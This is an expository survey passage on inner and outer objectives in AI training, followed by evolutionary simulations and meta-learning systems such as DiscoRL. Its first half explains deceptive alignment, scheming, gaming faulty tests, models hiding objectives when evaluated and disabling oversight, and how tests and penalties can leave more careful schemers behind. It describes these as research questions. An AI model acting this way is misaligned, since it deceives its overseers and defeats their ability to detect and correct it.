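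The third possibility is *deceptive alignment*, where the system knows the outer objective and acts on it only as a means to something else. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that crosses a small grid five times. The outer objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first two runs, and if it visits B in either of them, its objective becomes A. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A in the first two runs and to B in the rest.

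Hubinger and colleagues propose three necessary conditions for this:

1. The inner objective extends beyond the next change to the parameters. An agent concerned only with the present run would go straight to B.
2. The system knows that something is selecting it, and has some idea of what for.
3. The system expects the threat of modification to end at some point. The expectation need not be correct.

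They were unsure when training would favour an objective that meets the first condition, but thought it most likely in tasks that require planning across episodes. The second condition is easier to meet than it was in 2019, because language models learn from huge amounts of human text, some of which describes how developers train AI.

The same text may also make robust alignment easier. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a system might learn what the outer objective is before training had changed its own objective to match, and could then become deceptive. But *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current models have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. It argues that these concepts are therefore more likely to shape the models' motivations, although a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it.

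It is also unclear whether deception would protect the inner objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect the objective of a fully deceptive system to "crystallise", because it no longer affects the system's actions in training and so selection puts little pressure on it to change. But Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues from the same premise that the objective may drift, because nothing keeps it fixed while training continues to adjust the network. A system that foresaw this drift would have less reason to deceive. Deception also takes computation to look for opportunities to defect, though on a hard task this could be a relatively small share of the total.

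### Counting goals

Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His main argument for expecting schemers is that good performance in training may help with almost any long-term goal. If so, a huge variety of goals would lead a system to perform well by scheming, while only much more specific goals would lead it to perform well without scheming. He gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a goal-directed model that was somewhat above human level, understood its situation and was trained with the methods of 2023.

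Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Training can also reach bad solutions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is wrong to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

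In the discussion of their essay, Hubinger and others objected that the parody counts functions when it should count parameter settings, because training searches through settings and many of them can produce the same function. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A general rule for addition takes 8 bits and leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs contain it. A table of the training answers takes 16 bits and leaves 4 free, so only 16 programs contain it. Programs with the table can behave in more ways on new problems, but programs with the rule are 256 times as common. By this count, most networks that fit the data should generalise, as they do in practice.

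The repaired argument depends on which objectives are simple. Hubinger and colleagues expected several pseudo-aligned objectives to be simpler than any robustly aligned one. Carlsmith thinks schemers gain little from simplicity, because every capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values anyway, and guesses that the disadvantage of having to do extra reasoning outweighs the gain. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this, even though countless stranger objectives would also have fitted those episodes.

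*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the remaining difficulty. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. Similarly, the proportion of "bad" goals depends on how one describes the space of goals. A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable description. The author replies that most DNA sequences for an animal cleverer than a mouse would not produce legs either, yet evolution produces legs reliably. Counting gives a reason not to assume that a system has the right objective, but estimating the probability that it does requires knowing how training selects among goals.

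Belrose and Pope also question whether there is an inner objective to count. They hold that talk of goals is only a way to classify behaviour, and cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. They think the puzzle has no precise answer, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

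Even an explicit inner objective may not lead to scheming. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a stronger search to produce plans that exploit flaws in the predictor, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the management. This is a good reason not to assume that every inner search leads to a bid for power. But a hospital that never operates has still failed, so the example does not show that the inner objective is harmless or irrelevant.

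### What reward does to a policy

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the system need not come to pursue reward itself. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment mostly concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing it could train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

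Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the red door. This is another case of underdetermination, and it counts against assuming that a trained agent's objective must be reward, though it does not rule that objective out. An agent that faces many different tasks might learn to work out what each one rewards, because reward is the only thing they have in common. Turner originally thought that a system would acquire other objectives before it had any concept of reward. He has since revised this part of his argument, because a language model already has the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

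### Which motivations selection favours

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to combine these arguments. They treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result, and it is fit to the extent that the behaviour it causes in training increases its own influence later. They estimate a pattern's fitness with a causal diagram that runs from the AI's actions, through reward, to the pattern's influence after deployment.

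For a coding agent that earns reward from passing tests and from the approval of an automatic grader, the diagram contains three kinds of motivation with maximum fitness:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, continued influence or something else closely tied to being selected.
- Schemers pursue a consequence of being selected, such as long-term power, and so try to be selected as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation, that together earn full reward.

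All three behave the same way in training if they are competent enough. They may behave very differently afterwards, as Mallen emphasises in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026). A schemer might disable oversight when it gets a chance, while many kludges would carry on much as before.

The motivation the developers intended may not be among the fittest. Suppose that 5 of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. An agent that tries to write correct programs passes 95, whereas one that tries to pass the tests by any means passes 100. Selection therefore favours the unintended motivation. Developers can repair the tests or, as Mallen and Shlegeris suggest, change the instructions during training to match what the reward favours.

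The model combines fitness with what training would tend to produce apart from selection on behaviour, which Mallen and Shlegeris compare to the prior in Bayes' theorem. When several motivations are equally fit, their relative likelihood depends on the prior, just as equally fit types keep their relative shares in the replicator equation. Imitation of human text, simplicity and speed contribute to the prior. A motivation can also survive without being the fittest, because training stops early and a model may never try the behaviour that would have earned more reward.

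The model therefore helps organise the disagreement, but it doesn't settle it. The counting argument becomes a claim about the prior, and Turner's argument is partly a claim about the order in which motivations form. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that if early lessons strongly shape later ones, a single diagram of causes will predict poorly. Mallen later added that the model omits cultural processes among AIs and an AI's own reflection on its motivations, and that this reflection could turn out to be the main influence.

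### When the outer level can correct the inner one

A mismatch does less harm if the outer optimiser can detect it and act in time, which depends partly on how often it acts. Gradient descent acts constantly during training but stops afterwards, unless developers keep training the system while people use it. Rare faults are also hard to catch. A fault that appears in one task in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tests and a 95% chance in 3,000, if the tests resemble real use.

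Selection also can't correct an error that destroys whatever does the selecting. Bankruptcy can correct a market because other firms remain when one fails. But if many AI systems share a fault and run essential infrastructure, they may all fail at once. Hubinger and colleagues cite a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which such a failure is too large to recover from.

The hardest case is an inner optimiser that can influence its own selection. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can react to signs that it is under evaluation, several hidden objectives can produce identical behaviour throughout the evaluation, so no number of such tests would identify the objective. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a system that makes itself fragile to changes in its objective, so that gradient descent does not change that objective.

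Correction can also make the remaining problems harder to find. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts the offer, but a schemer that wants to stay in use may refuse. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate models have the intended motivation, 15 seek reward and 5 scheme. Suppose also that the developers' tests catch 90% of the reward-seekers but only 20% of the schemers. After the developers discard the models they catch, an average of 1.5 reward-seekers and 4 schemers remain. The proportion of bad models falls from 20% to about 6%, but schemers now make up 73% of the bad ones instead of 25%.

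Training against misbehaviour can have a similar effect within a single model. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes a ratchet in which each round of penalties produces a more careful version of the same strategy, until developers no longer observe any misbehaviour. The post proposes satisfying a model's preferences when this takes few resources, such as by giving it a high score, as long as nobody catches it undermining control. This removes one reason to deceive, but a model with more ambitious aims would still have others. Inspecting a model's internal computations could help more, because the model has less control over how they look than over what it does, but the inspection would have to be reliable enough to find objectives that the model's behaviour conceals.

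### Four safeguards

In an Arbital article on optimisation daemons, its term for unplanned inner optimisers, Yudkowsky lists four safeguards and asks for at least one of them wherever optimisation pressure acts. Some work better than others for today's systems.

1. The pressure is reliably too weak to create an inner optimiser. Yudkowsky's view that this held for existing systems remains plausible for small models with narrow tasks. It is not a safe assumption for large language models, which train on an enormous variety of tasks and can compare possible answers in writing before they choose one.
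2. The system cannot represent an inner optimiser, however strong the pressure. Yudkowsky's example is a three-layer network without internal memory. Simple classifiers may still qualify, but a language model that rereads its own output has a working memory and can carry out long computations step by step.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating other reasoning systems by accident. Current models can explain the problem, but an explanation is poor evidence that they would reliably avoid it while working on something else. This safeguard also comes too late if gradient descent has already made the AI itself an inner optimiser with the wrong objective.
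4. The AI creates only agents that share all its goals and safety properties. An AI that delegates work to copies of itself comes close, because the copies have the same parameters. But a kludge of motivations may act differently when a copy receives different instructions, and if the original has the wrong objective, the copies have it too.

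## Simulations of evolution that produces learners

In a computer simulation, a researcher can choose what selection favours, what organisms inherit and how they learn, then change one of these and run evolution again. Early simulations tested whether learning makes evolution's search easier. Later ones tested which inner objective works best for a learner when selection favours something else.

### Finding one combination in a million

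Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections. Only one arrangement helps it reproduce, and all the others are equally useless. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life.

There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements. Without switches, an organism with 19 correct genes reproduces no more than one with none, so selection can't favour organisms that are closer to the good arrangement. An organism with switches can learn by setting them all at random on each trial and keeping the settings if it finds the good arrangement. If all its fixed genes are correct and it makes 1,000 trials, its chance of success depends on how many switches it has to set.

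| Correct fixed genes | Switches | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |

Selection can now favour a partial solution, because each further correct gene halves the number of settings left to search. A single gene fixed at the wrong value reduces the chance of success to zero. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless, subset" of the genes.

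Offspring inherit the switches but not the settings their parents learned. Even so, correct fixed genes spread, so later generations are born with much of what earlier ones had to learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. In the simulation, the population found the good arrangement after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, whereas evolution without learning never found it. There was little selection pressure to fix the last few switches, because organisms could nearly always set them correctly in a few trials.

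Learning also helped the solution survive mating. Without learning, a successful organism would have fewer than one successful offspring on average, because mating with almost any partner breaks up the combination. Learning raised the average above one. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that one learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution's search as producing and testing a new organism, while taking far less time and energy.

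They deliberately chose an extreme case in which partial solutions don't help an organism reproduce. When partial solutions do help, evolution can improve them step by step and the Baldwin effect matters much less. They also assumed that the organism recognises the good arrangement when it finds it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, object that the experimenter made this judgement for the organism. Each organism in the model does search, but the search stops exactly when the outer objective is met, so the inner and outer objectives cannot differ.

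### An inherited evaluator

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let the evaluation evolve as well. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network chooses the agent's moves, and the evaluation network uses what the agent senses to rate how good its situation is as a single number.

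An agent inherits both networks, but only the action network changes during its life. Learning makes a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises after it, and less likely if the evaluation falls. The evaluation network therefore supplies an inner objective that evolution sets and the agent cannot change. An agent whose evaluation rose near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably leave few descendants.

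In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) say that the published account of the original experiment included no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each type of agent, measuring how long each population lasted.

| Type of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
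|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Agents that combined evolution and learning survived longest, but evolution added only about 61 steps to what learning achieved alone. The agents that only learned inherited nothing, so selection had not shaped their evaluations, yet they got most of the benefit. The form of the learner mattered more than evolution. Agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of networks survived for 1,149.1 steps on average with learning alone. The 2,000-step trials may have been too short for selection to improve the evaluations much.

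Batali and Grundy note that the original evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Because these determine which agents die and which reproduce, a good evaluation network was easy to evolve. In their own simulations, agents moved among 16 numbered states that raised, lowered or did not affect fitness, and the input did not indicate which states were good. Learning reliably helped in only one of three such worlds, where one type of agent reached an average fitness of 0.44 after 200 generations without learning and 0.63 with it. In that world, it was fairly easy to learn which states were good and where each action led, but hard to learn directly which action to take. Evolution could therefore supply the evaluation of states, while agents learned the effects of their actions.

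Even in that world, the agents' evaluations did not match fitness exactly. For the same type of agent, the correlation between the two levelled off at a little over 0.7. Some of the mismatch was useful because it made the agents more likely to act well.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a precise question. They define the optimal reward function as the one whose learner attains the highest expected fitness:

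$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here *A* is a learning agent and *r* is a reward function it might have. *E* is an environment drawn at random from the set *P*, *h* is the history of the agent's life in *E* while it learns from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. The agent learns only from *r*, and *F* is used to select the best *r*. The best reward function depends on the agent as well as the environments, so a different agent may need a different one.

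Their first experiment uses a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. During each life, one corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

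The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a value between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Lives lasted 75,000 steps. The best reward function had these values:

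| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. This reward function beat every one based on fitness alone, whatever values it assigned to eating and not eating. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness also depended on the size of the penalty, peaking sharply at 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

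The table also shows that interpreting an inner objective one number at a time can be misleading. The value for being fed and thirsty is twice the value for being fed and not thirsty, but this does not mean that the agents sought thirst. They were rarely in either state, because eating stops hunger for only one step. Singh and colleagues also ignored both values when they calculated the penalty.

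The penalty helps because it gives feedback sooner. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn to make a long walk to the water even though the reward comes after another long walk back. With the penalty, its reward rises as soon as it drinks. Evolution can build in the penalty because water helps in every environment, but each agent still has to learn where the water is.

### Boxes and worms

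In the second experiment, food is inside two boxes. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and a closed box always contains food. In one version, though, no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot directly raise its fitness during that half.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one for the delayed version gave a fed agent 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if one was. A hungry agent got −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box briefly raised its reward even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes, and began eating at nearly their full rate when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at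 that point.

The better agents also ran back and forth between the boxes, which was worthwhile because a box took 10 steps on average to close and the walk usually took fewer. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports that agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. The difference was even larger in the paper's third experiment, where a bird searches for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors.

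This bird is an optimiser even in the strict sense, because it learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it at every step. But the model assumes that what the bird observes now is all that matters. It has no memory of which corridors the bird has already checked, so it predicts worms where the bird found them before. Over 10,000 steps, a bird whose only reward was for eating ate about 1.1 worms on average. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function produced a bird that ate 408.7:

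$$r = 0.147\times(\text{1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0})+0.989\times\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bird gets most of its reward for doing something it has not done recently. This makes it check the corridors in turn, which compensates for the missing memory.

### What happens as the learner improves

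These results depend on the learners' limits. Singh and colleagues argue that a fitness-based reward would eventually lead to the best behaviour if an agent lived long enough in an unchanging environment, could represent it properly and had a learning method that always converges. They did not test this by removing the limits one by one.

A longer life would help some of their agents but not others. Suppose an agent that gets reward only for eating takes 10,000 steps to learn to fetch water, while one with a thirst penalty takes 2,000, and both eat equally well afterwards. The first agent eats about 11% less over 75,000 steps, but only 0.1% less over 7.5 million. A longer life would not fix the bird's model, so the bird would also need a memory.

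The gap disappears for an agent that behaves perfectly from birth, because rewarding it for fitness already produces the highest fitness possible. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argued something similar about human desires: an agent that fully understood the world would do best to aim for the most descendants, but one that doesn't benefits from valuing things like food and sex. Similarly, firms in some economic models earn more by aiming for something other than maximum profit, and engineers tune internal rewards in large game-playing systems.

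The gap can close without the inner objective matching the outer one, because selection cannot distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour. A better learner that kept an old reward might even do worse. The bird can earn up to 0.989 for an action it has not taken recently, but eating a worm adds only 0.147. A bird with a perfect model could therefore spend much of its time on useless actions it had not taken recently, such as flying into walls. Selection would have to adjust the reward as the learner improved.

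A poorly chosen reward can also make learning harmful. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) built a world where agents decide for themselves whether to mate. When the agents learned from rewards for energy, they lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. A built-in reward for mating solved the problem, but direct rewards for reproduction can also go wrong. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) gives its agents a bonus of 0.2 for dividing, and notes that learning can reinforce division even when repeated division is ecologically harmful.

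### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In the experiments on optimal rewards, a program scored a fixed list of reward functions. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let rewards evolve without a program scoring them. Agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving, and those with more energy live longer and have more offspring. Each newborn inherits a reward for eating and a reward for moving, both with small random changes. The reward for moving can be negative. The newborn's action network starts from scratch, so it has to learn all its behaviour during its life.

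The population started with both numbers near zero and evolved for 300 to 400 generations, in five separate runs. The reward for food became positive in nearly all agents. Kanagawa and Doya expected a penalty for movement to evolve, since moving uses energy. A slight penalty evolved in three runs, but a large positive reward evolved in the other two. They suggest that this reward gets newborns moving before they have found any food, though it may make experienced foragers waste energy. The same outer objective and world thus produced inner objectives that penalised movement in some runs and rewarded it in others.

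The environment also affected how strongly selection acted on the rewards. When food was plentiful, the reward for eating stayed small and the reward for movement showed no clear trend, probably because agents could survive without learning much. When the food supply moved from place to place, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

Later simulations use more complex worlds. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators and lets inherited rewards depend on what the agents sense as well as on food and movement. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) tests a method for updating rewards as a simulated ecosystem changes, arguing that a fixed reward function limits how well agents can adapt.

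### Evolution as a bias on learning

Evolution can also prepare a learner without giving it an objective. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolved the starting parameters of neural networks. In each generation, every network trained briefly by gradient descent, and selection favoured those that performed best afterwards. Offspring inherited the parameters their parent had before training, with small random changes, so they could not inherit what the parent had learned.

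One task was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly and sing. Unevolved networks needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. But the evolved networks could not do the task without training. On a second task, untrained evolved networks balanced a pole for about 5 steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than networks with random parameters. Evolution had built in only a readiness to learn, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation it had gradually built in part of the solution.

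The journal eLife published the study with its reviews and called the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a comparison without selection, to see how much of the improvement came from repeated training and random changes alone. Another pointed out that similar methods already existed, and that the result may depend heavily on the amount of training. Networks got 100 training passes per generation during evolution, and the final ones needed only slightly more than that to succeed. The networks also evolved on the same task later used to test them, whereas animals have to learn many different things.

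*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that reward could become less important as species evolve. In its scenario, animals first learn only from reward. Mutations then let other information influence their learning, and selection keeps the influences that help. As these accumulate, a species depends less on explicit reward. If this happens, looking for a reward function inside an evolved learner may reveal only part of what guides it.

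### The choice of reward space

Singh and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that selection can favour an inner objective that differs from the outer one. They kept the learner and its world the same and changed only the reward, so the reward must account for the difference in fitness. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that rewarding a learner for fitness is always the best way to make it fit.

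These experiments cannot show how often evolution would find such a reward, because a computer checked every option on the list. They also cannot show how a learner first evolves, because the researchers supplied the learning method. The list also limits what can emerge. A reward function with four values for hunger and thirst cannot represent a desire for descendants, or a plan to satisfy a selector now and pursue something else later. The absence of scheming in these simulated worlds is therefore no evidence about whether selection would favour it in a system that could represent such a plan.

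Small details of a toy world can also change its outcome. Kanagawa and Doya chose rates of energy use that kept their population alive. When they doubled the energy used for movement, the population died out in all ten runs.

*Habitats* (2026) writes rewards as computer code, which allows a much larger range of them, including forms the researchers did not list in advance. A language model examines the surviving agents and their reward code, then plans the next generation by combining code from up to three parents or starting afresh. But the model is instructed to guide evolution using measures of quality and diversity, so what evolves also depends on those measures and on which rewards the model proposes.

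## Machine-learning systems built with several levels of learning

Engineers build nested learners because an outer loop that improves how a system learns can greatly reduce the trial and error it needs on each new task. They choose the levels, so they know how many loops run, what each one changes and which score guides it. Experiments on such systems can test whether an outer loop finds a good inner learner, and whether that learner still works on tasks outside its training.

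### A learning method inside a network's memory

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network to choose between two arms. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own probability and 0 otherwise. The probabilities stayed fixed for an episode of 100 choices and then changed. The outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusted the network's parameters over 20,000 episodes to increase its reward. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed, and it had to use its memory to adapt within an episode.

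The researchers then froze the parameters and ran 300 new episodes. The network still identified the better arm, and lost less reward than two human-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB. A third method, mathematically optimal for this problem, did better than the network. When the researchers removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance, so the network had been learning from reward during each episode. These results average the best 5 of 100 training settings, so a typical training run may do worse.

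*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) describes the same arrangement as a slow learning algorithm that produces a fast one. Its network also performed nearly as well as human-designed methods on small problems, and the approach worked on a larger task that required navigating from images. Neither design gives the fast learner a separate objective. The network might compare estimates of the two arms or follow a compact rule, as in the T-maze.

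### An evolved loss function

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) makes the inner objective explicit. In the inner loop, an agent starts with random parameters and uses gradient descent to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. A second neural network calculates this loss from the agent's recent history. The outer loop improves the second network with evolution strategies, scoring each altered copy by the reward new agents earn after training with it. The agent therefore changes every few steps, while the second network changes only after complete training runs.

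In tasks where the agent's observations revealed how well it was doing, the loss network did not receive the reward as an input, so the agent learned entirely from a substitute that evolution had fitted to reward. At first, the designers also mixed in a human-designed loss, which they gradually removed.

In an OpenAI test, the outer loop evolved a loss that trained simulated four-legged "ants" to walk to targets in the right half of an arena. The researchers then froze the loss and placed a target in the left half, and new ants learned to walk left. Agents trained by the RL² method kept walking right. An evolved loss can therefore work on a task that was not in its training, perhaps because it rewards progress instead of storing a direction. But OpenAI did not expect the ants' loss to help with a very different task, such as the video game Space Invaders, whereas engineers use the same human-designed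 losses for both games and robots.

### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player takes thousands of actions in a match, and agents trained only on the final result learned nothing.

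The designers therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards. Players in the game get points for events such as capturing a flag, and the table set a reward for each of 13 point values. The inner loop was ordinary reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusted an agent's network to earn more of that agent's rewards. It used batches of 32 stretches of play, each 100 steps long.

The outer loop, called population-based training, changed the rewards and the learning settings. It periodically compared two agents by estimating from past matches which would win. If one was clearly weaker, the loop replaced its network, rewards and settings with copies of the other's. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down. The agent played at least 1,000 games before the outer loop could change it again, so the inner loop had time to learn from the new rewards.

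*Human-level performance* reports that a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans, on maps that were new to both. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. Agents that learned from the game's standard points, without the outer loop, stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of evolved rewards, because the agents trained with the outer loop also had a population of varied opponents and a more elaborate memory.

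Winning was the outer objective, and the points were proxies for it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent could collect many points while neglecting its opponents and losing the match. An outer loop that compares agents by wins can remove such an agent, but only during training. After studying a pair of trained agents on one complex map for six hours, two professional game testers could win consistently by avoiding the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

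### Three loops and a withheld task

Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, added a third loop. The tasks resemble memory tests for laboratory animals. A network of 70 artificial neurons receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and has to give the right answer, also 0 or 1. One task is to answer 1 only if both signals were 1. There are four possible pairs of signals and so 16 possible tasks.

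| Loop | What changes | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Inherited connections, and how easily each one can change | 1,000 generations of 1,000 networks | Average error in the last 100 trials of a life |
| Lifetime | The strength of the connections | 400 trials of one task | Error on each trial |
| Trial | Only the activity of the neurons | One second | None |

Miconi withheld the task of reporting whether the two signals match. He also withheld its mirror image, so that a network could not succeed by reversing its answers to that task. Networks evolved on the other 14 tasks learned the withheld task, while unevolved networks learned little about it in 400 trials.

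The three loops are not all optimisers in the strict sense. The shortest loop only holds the first signal in memory until the second arrives. In the middle loop, the network makes random changes to its neurons' activity and strengthens those that reduce errors. Miconi supplied this trial-and-error rule, and evolution found starting connections that made it effective. The experiment therefore shows how an outer loop can improve an existing learner.

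### DiscoRL

Human experts have traditionally written the update rules of reinforcement learning, which determine how an agent changes after each experience, but some systems now learn these rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described a system that learned a rule from toy tasks alone. This rule could also train agents to play Atari video games to some extent. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, learned its rule from large sets of complex games.

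A neural network called the meta-network acts as the update rule. It starts with random parameters, so at first it gives agents useless lessons. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Each agent plays its own game. It produces a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, along with several predictions. Two of these, *y* and *z*, have no meaning assigned in advance.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and rewards. It then supplies targets for the policy and for the two unlabelled predictions.
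3. The agent adjusts its parameters θ to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several such adjustments, the system estimates how well the agents now perform and works out how to change the meta-network's parameters η so that agents would perform better.

Step 3 lowers the loss

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{u\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D(\hat u,u_\theta)\Big]$$

where *u* stands in turn for the policy π and the predictions *y* and *z*, a hat marks a target from the meta-network, *D* measures the distance between a target and the agent's output, and *L*_aux trains some conventional predictions, such as the value of each action. Step 4 uses the meta-gradient

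$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta\theta)(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big]$$

The first factor is how a small change to the meta-network would have changed the agent, and the second is how that change in the agent would affect its expected reward *J*. Suppose that raising one number in the meta-network by 0.01 would have raised one of the agent's parameters by 0.02, which would have earned the agent 0.1 more reward. The system would then raise that number slightly. In practice it combines such calculations over millions of parameters and many agents.

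In DiscoRL, the inner objective is to match the targets, and the outer objective is reward. According to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026), agents play for 20 million to 200 million steps before new ones replace them. The meta-network keeps what it has learned from one generation of agents to the next.

The first rule, Disco57, came from 128 agents playing 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86, higher than any earlier human-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. But Disco57 was trained on the same games, so the score does not show whether the rule works elsewhere.

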